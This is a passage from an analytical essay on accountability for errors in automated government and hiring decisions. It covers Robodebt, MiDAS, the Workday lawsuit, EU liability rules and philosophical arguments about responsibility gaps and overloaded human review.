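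In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification and cannot use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. For cities, Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments need the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains how it has responded. He would still hold operators partly responsible, but would judge them less harshly if the agency should not have used the algorithm or could not reasonably have expected them to oversee it.

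Pell's office would probably pass the first stage for its benefit formula, which needs no discretion and gives the right answer when the income is right. It would have trouble justifying the averaging, because it would have to explain how a yearly total shows what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The experiments might not reveal this problem. If researchers gave clerks test cases with incomes the software had already averaged, and marked the answers against the same figures, the clerks would appear to do well, so Green's scheme also needs a check on the original records.

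### Whether agencies would treat the justification as a formality

An agency could fill in Green's report as a formality. Green does not answer this objection directly, but parts of his proposal would help, since the agency has to produce evidence and an outside body can refuse permission. However, he also describes strong public participation as "an open challenge", and without it the second stage may be a weak check.

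Amsterdam's Smart Check suggests that sincerity is not enough either, since the pilot's results contradicted the city's careful tests. The council of benefit recipients that rejected the project had no power to stop it. Under Green's scheme, a body with that power might have prevented the pilot. Some people would then have avoided a needless investigation, but nobody would have learned how the model performed on real applications.

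Carney is more pessimistic about governments. He argues that consultation usually ends as token approval of a plan that officials have already chosen, and that no government will publicise a large savings measure before announcing its budget. Ministers expected Robodebt to save $4 billion or more, so they were unlikely to submit it to public comment first. Carney thinks hearings before an independent body would probably be an adequate safeguard, but that cost, delay and politics have always ruled them out. He suggests that governments at least launch such measures as trials that they can change, which the finance department would have to accept even if the savings shrank. He disagrees with Green mainly about what governments will agree to. Laws like Cambridge's show that some governments will bind themselves, but a city council approving surveillance cameras has far less money at stake than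 the ministers behind Robodebt did.

### Who answered for Robodebt

For years the Australian government avoided defending Robodebt before the kind of forum Bovens describes. According to Carney, only about one in 2,000 of the debts reached an outside tribunal. Officials often declined to make the final decision a person needed before appealing. The tribunal still ruled against the scheme in about 210 cases, but its first-level hearings were private and it did not publish its reasons. The government appealed none of these rulings, and the Royal Commission found that this was deliberate. The government wanted to avoid a public hearing, where a loss could have undone the whole scheme.

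The government did eventually pay. In 2021 a federal judge approved a class action settlement of $112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts, and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration". Its victims later challenged that settlement as inadequate. In June 2026 the court approved a second one, which added $475 million in compensation and cost the government $548.5 million in all. These sums and the $1.751 billion in refunds and cancelled debts make up the total of about $2.4 billion:

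1,751 + 112 + 548.5 = 2,411.5 million.

The Royal Commission made ministers and officials explain themselves in public, and its 2023 report criticised many of them by name. It could not punish anyone, but in a sealed section of the report it referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission: five public servants and Scott Morrison, who had been social services minister in 2015 and later became prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first declined to investigate. It reversed that decision after an inspector found that the commission's head had a conflict of interest, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*.

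The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (March 2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. In both cases the conduct was deception about averaging. Mark Withnell was a senior manager at the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme. In 2015 he told two officials at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, that the proposal would not involve averaging, although he knew averaging would be central to it. The commission was not satisfied that he also meant to mislead the cabinet committee that considered the proposal, because colleagues might have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no new law.

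Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, misled the Ombudsman when he investigated the scheme in 2017. The commission found that when his office asked for documents, she left out legal advice from 2014. She also knowingly gave the false impression that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging after that advice, and that the scheme therefore no longer needed new legislation.

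Neither of them is likely to face a criminal court. Witnesses must answer the National Anti-Corruption Commission's questions, but prosecutors cannot use their answers against them. Withnell told investigators that he had written the changes that made the proposal appear to exclude averaging. The commission concluded that without such admissions there was not enough evidence to refer either case to prosecutors. It cleared Morrison because he had been entitled to rely on his department's advice. Monash Lens objects that this lets any minister escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised".

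Nobody was found corrupt for choosing to average people's income, and the anti-corruption commission did not re-examine the scheme as a whole. Individual officials came closest to being held accountable for running it in 2024, when the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of Human Services, had breached the public service's code of conduct. It could not demote or fine those who had already left. The main party to answer for the averaging itself was the government as an institution, which admitted in court that the scheme was unlawful and paid for it.

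This outcome supports the view that the organisation should answer for errors. An official who sincerely but wrongly believes that averaging is lawful is not corrupt, and several people can each contribute a little to a bad decision without any of them lying. If repayment had depended on finding a guilty individual, most victims would still be waiting for their money.

### Australian law since the Royal Commission

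Carney tested the reforms by imagining a new scheme that was legal but otherwise the same as Robodebt. He thinks it could still do great damage before anyone stopped it, because Robodebt produced about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously produced in a year.

People who appeal are in a better position than before. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the old tribunal in 2024, can publish its important rulings. It can also alert ministers, departments and an advisory council to a fault that affects many people, and the department then has three months to say what it has done. The first fault it reported was income apportionment, the older averaging error that may affect millions of debts. The council declined to hold an inquiry. Parliament instead passed retrospective legislation, with a compensation scheme that Carney calls arbitrary. A government with enough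 votes can change the law under which it would have had to pay, which is a weakness peculiar to holding governments responsible.

Transparency has improved less. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act, including federal agencies, have to state in their privacy policies whether computer programs use personal information to make significant decisions, but they don't have to explain how the programs work. The government also rejected the Royal Commission's recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so officials could still hide the details of another Robodebt in them.

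Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. The Royal Commission wanted one that would give people a clear path to review, require plain-language explanations of automation and open the business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also recommended a body to audit the systems. The government consulted on a framework in late 2024 and promised one in July 2026. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require risk assessments, explanations and a public register, and would let the Ombudsman audit systems, according to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a site that tracks the Australian parliament. Four of Chaney's five other bills on the site were dropped from the parliamentary agenda, so this one's prospects are probably poor. Carney would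 go further by creating a regulator with enforcement powers and having the government build its own software if suppliers insist on secrecy.

### Whether paying changes anyone's conduct

Critics object that compensation paid by taxpayers or an insurer does not hurt the people who made the bad decision. In the earlier example, an $8 million compensation bill deters the benefits office only if the office pays it from its own budget. If the treasury pays, the managers still see a gain of $5 million.

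Robodebt gives this objection some support. Carney draws on work by Jacob Priergaard, who traced the scheme to how Australian departments have to find savings. Human Services could not change welfare policy, which belonged to another department, so it could save money only by delivering services more cheaply or enforcing the rules more strictly. The government counted the savings in its 2015 budget, but the court approved the second settlement 11 years later, under a different government.

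A later scandal offers a rough test. In April 2022, less than a year after the first Robodebt settlement, a change in the law let officials choose whether to cancel the payments of unemployed people who missed certain requirements, but the automated system kept cancelling them as if there were no choice. After recognising the problem, the department responsible took ten months to pause the cancellations. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that some of the most severe penalties were due to resume in late October 2026, after what the department called "necessary IT changes" and better training. Welfare advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had fixed the unlawful decisions.

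The Robodebt payments did not make the whole government careful. But one failure can't show that they had no effect, because nobody can count the schemes that officials abandoned for fear of another settlement. This error was also different, because someone failed to update a system after the law changed and probably was not weighing the savings against the risk of having to pay. When a tribunal ruled against income apportionment in 2024, the government suspended debt recovery fairly quickly, which it had not done with Robodebt.

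How well liability deters errors should depend on how the money is collected. A treasury could charge compensation to the department that caused the harm, although a benefits office with a smaller budget might then employ fewer clerks and serve later claimants worse. Private insurers can raise the premium of a firm with a bad record or make it pay the first part of every claim. The objection is much stronger if all firms pay the same premium regardless of their record. In any case, it applies only to deterrence, since Pell would still get her money back even if paying her did not make the office more careful.

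More worryingly, liability may make organisations behave worse. The more cases an organisation would have to correct, the more it gains by keeping an error quiet, as the Australian government did when it left 210 tribunal rulings unchallenged. In Britain, the government refused to change how Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, treats irregular earnings, partly because rebuilding the system would cost too much. A duty to compensate everyone therefore works poorly if the organisation alone decides whether to look for errors. Michigan's agency reviewed its unappealed fraud findings only under outside pressure.

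## The view that developers and suppliers should answer

When an office keeps quiet about a faulty averaging step, someone outside the office usually knows about it too. In Pell's case, the supplier's programmers wrote the code that spread her yearly income over 26 fortnights, and the supplier may have sold the same code to other offices. On this view, the supplier also owes Pell something, even though none of its staff opened her file.

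### What the developer knows and can fix

Developers make many of the choices that lead to upstream errors. They decide what a model is trained to predict, which past cases it learns from and what the code does with an incomplete record. They see the product's failures in testing before any customer does, and they later receive complaints from many customers, while each customer knows only about its own problems. Staff at Fujitsu, which supplied the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, knew of bugs in it while the Post Office was still prosecuting branch managers over missing money.

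A developer can also repair a fault for every customer at once. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer of the hospital algorithm, the new version was far less biased, and any hospital that used the product could have benefited. Such a repair can reach many customers. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, a Californian company that helps employers handle job applications, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). An employer that finds a fault in a scoring tool can stop using the tool but cannot correct it for the others.

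Developers often make it hard for customers to find faults, as SCHUFA did by keeping the factors behind its credit scores secret. A firm that keeps its method secret cannot reasonably leave its customers solely accountable for the results.

The argument is weaker for people who have already been harmed. The supplier could pay compensation and deliver corrected code, but the office would still have to reopen the cases.

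### Carelessness and defects

Pell could sue the supplier for negligence. To decide whether a party was careless, American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. A party is careless if it leaves out a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose it would cost the supplier $20,000 to add a warning that appears whenever the software estimates fortnightly income from a yearly total. Without the warning, there is a one-in-ten chance that an office will treat the estimates as proof and raise 500 false debts of $4,550 each. The expected harm is

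0.1 × 500 × 4,550 = 227,500

dollars, so leaving out the warning is careless.

Pell would still face two difficulties. The evidence of what the programmers knew is in the supplier's files. Courts in common-law countries are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss to someone who had no contract with the careless party, partly because such losses can spread to an unpredictable number of people.

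Under strict product liability, a manufacturer has to pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care. American law recognises three kinds of defect. In a manufacturing defect, one item departs from its design, like a bottle with a cracked neck. In a design defect, every item is dangerous in a way that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product.

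The software in Pell's case did not malfunction, so whether it was defective depends on who averaged the pay figures. If the supplier's code does the averaging, Pell can argue that the design is defective because the software could have asked for the job's start date instead. If the office averages the figures before loading them, the software works correctly on bad inputs, and the supplier is at fault, at most, for not warning the office or not flagging a suspicious pattern such as identical pay in every fortnight.

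The way a developer prepares data shapes the trained model itself, so a model trained on badly labelled cases can be defective even if every line of its code is correct, just as a well-designed ladder is defective if it is made from weak metal. But one wrong result proves little, because even a good statistical model makes mistakes. The claimant needs evidence that a better model was possible. Obermeyer and colleagues had that evidence only because they could compare the scores with medical records.

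### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The revised Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), will make European law clearer on software. It replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the new rules, also titled *Liability for defective products*. Products sold earlier stay under the old law.

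The Directive counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists stand-alone programs, software that customers use over the internet and AI systems among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Information alone isn't a product, so a faulty data file probably wouldn't count as one, but a program that mishandles the file could.

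A product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, and the effects of any ability to keep learning after it is sold. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, and so is a firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control.

The rules on evidence deal with the secrecy that makes software cases so hard to prove. A claimant who presents enough facts to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

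- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

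Such rules would suit Pell well, but the Directive does not cover her loss. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use professionally. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves create liability. A person who wrongly loses a benefit, a loan or a job therefore usually has no claim under the Directive.

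Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so someone who develops depression after a false debt notice could try to claim for the illness and the earnings lost because of it. They would have to persuade a court that a debt calculator lacked the "safety" people expect of it. A patient whose condition got worse because the hospital algorithm ranked her too low could make that argument more easily.

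In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have filled part of the gap. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some circumstances, that a developer's or user's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission said this would help, for example, in cases of discrimination by recruitment software. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that member governments and the European Parliament were unlikely to agree. Rejected applicants therefore do not get the Directive's help with evidence, but they can still rely on national laws on fault and discrimination. They can also use the GDPR to claim compensation for financial or other harm from an organisation that processed data unlawfully.

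### Provider, deployer and overseer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies mainly on duties that apply before anyone suffers harm. It calls the developer the "provider" and the organisation that uses the system the "deployer". The main duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include many that help make decisions about jobs, credit and public benefits. The Act places few duties directly on the overseer, the person who watches over the system for the deployer, but it requires the provider and deployer to make that person's job possible.

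| Matter | Provider | Deployer | What the overseer should get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Record how staff collected and prepared training and test data, and check these for gaps and bias | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative | Information about the data the system needs |
| Logging | Build a system that records events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | A record of what the system did |
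| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Appoint people with the competence, training and authority to do so | The power to reject a result |
| Faults | Correct, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | Monitor the system, report serious risks to the provider and suspend use | Someone who has to act on a warning |

This division matches each party's practical control better than a rule that makes the reviewer answer for everything. It also covers an employer that uses a tool for a task other than the one it was meant for. A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, substantially modifies a high-risk system, or puts its own name on one.

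This division of duties fits less well at the step where Pell's error entered. The provider's data duty covers training and test data, while the deployer's covers inputs it controls. Neither duty clearly covers averaging that the supplier's code performs on live records, though the provider must also make the system accurate and tell deployers about its known limits. A larger problem is that Pell's fixed formula would probably not count as AI under the Act, even though software that authorities use to reclaim benefits is on the high-risk list. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and its preamble excludes those that only carry out rules written by people.

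These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The National Law Review reports that they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education and credit. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in 2028. The amending law also gives organisations a wider legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help developers, who often cannot test for bias against a group because they do not know who belongs to it.

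Once the duties apply, regulators will be able to fine providers and deployers that breach them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. People affected by a high-risk system can complain to a regulator and ask the deployer to explain the system's part in the decision. The Act gives them no right to compensation, so it makes developers accountable mainly to regulators.

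### The lawsuits over MiDAS

The claimants in *Cahoo* sued the companies that had worked on Michigan's fraud system and individual agency staff. They relied on a federal statute that allows people to sue anyone who violates their constitutional rights while acting for a state. The statute is difficult to use against a supplier because the claimant has to show that a private company was acting for the government. That might be true of a firm that builds and helps run a system that issues fraud findings, but it clearly isn't true of one that sells an office its word processor.

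In 2019 the Sixth Circuit appeals court refused to dismiss the due process claims against the staff. After the parties had gathered evidence, two officials, Steven Geskey and Sharon Moffett-Massey, appealed. In *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023), the court granted them qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. One of the three judges dissented in part.

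The ruling seems fair to Geskey, who had testified that he advised against the decision rules for fraud, but it is less satisfactory as a general rule. When an agency adopts a new kind of system, there is often no earlier judgment on a similar one, so the first officials to use it have the best chance of immunity.

The appeals court did not decide whether the companies were liable. Fast Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions were involved in the 2023 appeal only because Suzette Heathcote wanted to join the case. The third company, SAS Institute, was not a party to either appeal. *Cahoo* therefore gives other claimants little guidance on when a supplier has to pay.

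The state paid instead. Michigan's Court of Claims approved a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024 in *Bauserman*, a separate class action against the agency, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr puts the number of people covered at about 3,000, an average of roughly $6,700 each before legal fees. The agency's director at the time said the lawsuit had "pointed out the limitations of our existing computer system", although the agency's own staff had decided that an unanswered questionnaire proved fraud. The agency has hired another private firm, Deloitte, to build a replacement.

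### Whether Workday acts for the employer

A lawsuit against Workday may produce a clearer answer for private suppliers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in February 2023 but did not sue any of the employers (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). American laws against discrimination at work apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer, so much of the case depends on whether Workday is such an agent.

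In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. She also rejected the argument that it was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). But she allowed a claim of *disparate impact*, meaning that an apparently neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. She found it plausible that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, which would make it their agent. By contrast, the maker of a spreadsheet program would not be an agent of an employer that used it to filter out everyone over 40.

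In common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under that person's control. This requirement is awkward for Mobley, because one of the best reasons to hold a supplier responsible is that employers cannot inspect or direct its scoring. Chang answers that the employer needs only the *right* to control the agent, even if it never uses that right. An employer can switch off a feature, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract, and the law already treats professionals as agents of clients who have no say in their professional judgement. This is a good answer, but it also makes it hard for an employer to deny that it has control.

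Chang proposes using "decisional weight" to determine which suppliers are liable. A supplier of a searchable database has none, while a supplier whose software rejects people before any recruiter sees them has a great deal. For tools that only recommend candidates, the weight depends on whether recruiters really consider the recommendation or almost always follow it. The test resembles the CJEU's question about how strongly banks relied on SCHUFA's score, and it has a similar weakness, since recruiters who almost always follow good recommendations may have checked them first. It would also make the supplier's liability depend on how carefully each customer's staff work, which the supplier may be unable to see.

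Other applicants have tried to avoid the question of agency. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in January 2026, they sued a supplier of recommendation software under the Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law. The federal Act requires firms that compile reports on people to follow reasonable procedures to keep the reports accurate, and lets people dispute their contents. If the courts apply it to hiring software, it could help especially with upstream errors, because applicants could correct a false record without proving that anyone discriminated.

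California has moved towards holding suppliers liable as well. Its 2025 regulations define an agent to include anyone who performs a function traditionally exercised by the employer, even if an automated system does part of the work. Chang sees the agreement between these regulations, Lin's rulings and the plaintiffs' complaint as strong support for the agency theory. The complaint should carry little weight, since lawyers naturally adopt a theory that a judge has accepted.

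In June 2026 Lin held that California's anti-discrimination law can apply to Workday even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also let a disability claim proceed. The plaintiffs allege that the software rejects people for indirect signs of illness, such as employment gaps. If so, the error lies in feature selection, and a recruiter who sees only a low score would have trouble noticing it.

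In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked her to certify a class action, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the software discriminated against anyone.

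Workday argues in its filings that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. The first point is serious, because someone whom the software never scored cannot have lost a job through its scoring. The second is weaker, because most applications fail with or without AI. In 2024, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. A list of rejections therefore cannot show whether the software is biased. That requires comparing the rates at which different groups succeed.

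Even this may be difficult for age. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the company's data did not include it. A tool that does not use age can still disadvantage older people through other features, and the disadvantage is harder to measure without age data. The age claim could also fail for a reason unrelated to suppliers. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have held that the age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, and Workday wants Lin to follow them.

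### When the customer wrote the specification

Suppliers object that they build what customers order. Workday told Fortune (2025) that its customers "maintain full control and human oversight of their hiring process" and that its tools compare applicants with qualifications the employer has chosen. In Michigan, the agency's staff wrote the decision rules for fraud and the programmers encoded them. It seems unfair to hold a programmer accountable for a government's policy.

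American law already handles this objection sensibly. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the father of a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned after a crash sued the manufacturer over an escape hatch that opened outwards and was held shut by water pressure. The Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The rule concerns federal contracts, but its reasoning also suits a benefits system. If Pell's office ordered the averaging and the supplier explained in writing that a yearly total does not show when someone earned the money, most of the blame belongs to the office. If the supplier noticed the problem and said nothing, it cannot fairly use the order as a defence.

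The supplier might reply that the office didn't need a warning, since anyone who administers a fortnightly benefit should know that incomes vary. That is a fair reply about averaging, which takes no technical skill to understand. It is weaker for a trained model, because the customer may have no way to learn that the developers used cost as a stand-in for illness.

The objection is also weaker for standard products than for custom-built ones. An employer chooses the qualifications for a job and may choose which features to switch on, but it does not usually design the method that turns a CV into a score, because the supplier sells the same method to thousands of customers. Responsibility should depend on who made the particular choice that caused the error, not on a supplier's general statement that customers are in control.

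### Contracts that pass the risk to the customer

Suppliers can also reduce their risk in advance through the software contract. They may promise nothing about accuracy, exclude certain losses and cap what the customer can recover, often at a sum linked to the fees the customer has paid. The contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's legal costs and damages. If Pell's office has indemnified its supplier and she wins a claim against the supplier, the office ends up paying.

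Chang considers such contracts a normal part of business. Chang thinks the law should first place liability on whoever effectively made the decision, and companies can then bargain over who bears the cost. Agency rules have applied to recruiters and staffing firms for decades without ruining them, so Chang sees no reason they would ruin software suppliers.

This is reasonable where both sides know the risks and have similar bargaining power. A small employer may have to accept a large supplier's standard terms, though, and neither side may know about an upstream error when they sign. An indemnity can also weaken the main practical argument for holding developers responsible, which is that they can repair a fault for everyone. Suppose a fault leads to $1 million a year in claims, spread evenly over 100 customers, and would cost $200,000 to repair. A supplier that pays the claims itself will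 make the repair. If the customers have indemnified it, each of them loses

1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000

dollars a year, and none has enough at stake to pay for the repair alone. The customers could press the supplier together, but first they would have to discover that they had the same problem.

The revised Product Liability Directive prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. It does not generally stop businesses from agreeing who will bear the cost, and it does not cover purely financial losses. Pell never signed the supplier's terms, so they would not normally bind her. They do affect whether the office can recover its own costs and how much it can find out about the code.

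A government department that buys a large system can negotiate different terms, such as requiring the supplier to list every point where the software estimates a missing value, report faults found by other customers, and give auditors access to the code. Such terms would probably raise the price, but they would have helped Pell's office a good deal, because the list of estimated values would have included her fortnightly income.

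## The view that sometimes no one can fairly be blamed

The clerk, the benefits office and the supplier could each have done something to prevent Pell's false debt. Some philosophers argue that not every harm a machine helps to cause is like this, and that in some cases it would be unfair to blame anyone. If they are right, someone harmed by a wrong decision may find no one to hold to account, however carefully a court or regulator investigates.

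### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre, made the argument that started this debate. It has four steps:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use changes the rules by which it acts, so its makers and users cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
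3. It is therefore unfair to hold any of them responsible for what it does.
4. People will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Harms for which no one is responsible will therefore become more common.

Matthias starts from the usual way of dividing responsibility for machines. The manufacturer's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who runs it as described is responsible for the results. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. This division fails when a machine changes its own rules after delivery, because no manual can describe its behaviour in advance.

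One of his examples is a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the average wait will eventually reach a minimum, but could not have foreseen this particular wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so no designer could have prevented them all.

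Matthias accepts that sometimes no one is to blame for a loss. If a technician on Earth, working with a 20-minute radio delay, steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, no one is at fault and society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will greatly increase the number of such cases.

He mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Under product liability, a victim may get compensation even if no one deserves blame. He also concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without an adequate warning. This concession is large because a manufacturer can warn buyers about a type of error without being able to predict any particular one.

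### Whether the argument covers upstream errors

The argument does not apply to Pell's debt. Her office's software used a fixed formula, and anyone who knew about the averaging could have worked out the result by hand. Matthias himself exempts conventional programs. He attributes their errors to the programmer and thinks it is always possible to find and fix them. This can be unfair to programmers, since customers sometimes order the faulty step, but it means that Robodebt and MiDAS fall outside his responsibility gap.

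Trained models are closer to his examples. Amsterdam's developers were careful, but their model's bias changed direction in the pilot for reasons nobody has explained. It would be harsh to blame them for not foreseeing that. But they could foresee that a model might behave differently on real applications, which is why cities run pilots. If Amsterdam had skipped the pilot and used the model on everyone, failing to foresee the change would have been a poor excuse.

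Upstream errors can also make blame difficult when several people contribute to them. People made every faulty choice in Pell's case, but no one person had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the false debt. This is the problem of many hands. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, distinguishes it from a true responsibility gap, in which no one is responsible. Its example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the bulkheads on the car deck were not watertight. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was to work out who had contributed what.

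Robodebt resembles the ferry case, since the Royal Commission criticised many people by name. But an upstream error can also occur when everyone acts reasonably. Suppose the tax office changes a field in its files from the date people earned their wages to the date employers paid them, and its warning to the benefits office gets lost. The benefits office tests its data every month, but sends out 30 false debts before the next test. Probably no one is to blame for those 30. If the office then ignores the test or the complaints, it is to blame for the debts that follow. Periods when no one is to blame should be short in any organisation that looks for errors, because a system that repeats a mistake also produces evidence of it.

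### Four kinds of gap

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Matthias considers only blame. They describe four gaps and argue that systems that do not learn, including ordinary bureaucracies, can produce them too.

| Gap | What is missing | Pell's case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Little or no gap, because managers could have asked how the software fills in missing records |
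| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own part to others | The clerk cannot tell Pell where the $1,000 a fortnight comes from |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain and justify the decision to a forum, such as a court | No one at the office understands the supplier's code well enough to explain it to the tribunal |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing the harm is their job, and are able and motivated to do it | The programmer assumes that the office will check the averages, and the office assumes that the supplier has done so |

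An upstream error most clearly opens a gap in public accountability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give three reasons why this gap has grown as programmers and data analysts have taken over discretion from officials. Private firms write much of the software and do not answer to voters. Courts and the public seldom see the technical work. Agencies also share far more data with one another than they used to, so a person with a wrong record may not know which agency to ask. Dutch parents on the tax authority's blacklist had this problem.

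The gap in active responsibility comes earlier than the others and probably leads to many of them. Some people do not realise that preventing the harm is their duty, like a programmer who thinks that the use of an average is the customer's business. Others realise it but lack the skill, the will or the power to act. The Michigan employees who warned about MiDAS were willing to act but lacked the power.

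Closing one gap can leave the others open. If the office refunded Pell, she would be compensated, but no one would have explained the debt or taken charge of the averaging step. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "legal solutionism" for the belief that new liability rules could solve the whole problem. They are equally doubtful about relying on explainable AI, because people who understand a system after an accident may still have had no way to foresee what it would do.

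### The responsibility vacuum

In *The Responsibility Vacuum*, Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) apply the pessimistic view to organisations. They write about software firms in which AI agents write code, automatic tests check it and an employee approves each change. A responsibility vacuum exists when a decision has taken effect although no one had both the formal authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity here means being able to work out, in the time available, what inputs went into the decision, how the system processed them and how the result could be wrong.

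They argue that vacuums arise as the number of decisions grows. Let G be the number of decisions a day that need approval, and H the number that people can properly verify. Reviewers can understand what they approve as long as G is no larger than H. Suppose that a benefits office's software produces 2,000 results a day and that four reviewers can each check 50 in an eight-hour day. Then

H = 4 × 50 = 200,

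and G is ten times as large. A proper check takes 480 ÷ 50 = 9.6 minutes. If the four reviewers share out all 2,000 results, each result gets 480 ÷ 500 = 0.96 minutes, or about 58 seconds. They still sign every one, and the signature looks the same in the files whether or not the reviewer understood the case. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review".

Extra automatic checks may make this worse. A reviewer with 58 seconds will look at whatever is quickest to read. If the screen shows green ticks beside "identity matched" and "calculation correct", the reviewer has less reason to open the file. In Pell's case, both ticks would be accurate. Romanchuk and Bondar expect reviewers to stop consulting original material as a matter of routine, so that H falls.

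They measure nothing, and their examples are schematic. This does not matter for the arithmetic, since nobody needs an experiment to know that four people cannot do 320 hours of checking in a day. But they also claim that beyond some threshold careful review stops altogether instead of gradually getting worse, which is a claim about how people behave and needs evidence. The reviewers could, for example, check 200 results properly and approve the rest unread. If they picked the 200 at random, and 5 per cent of all results contained the same recognisable error, the chance of missing it for a whole day would be

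0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

Nine in ten results would still go out unchecked, so the sample would protect few individual claimants, but it would reveal a faulty step very quickly.

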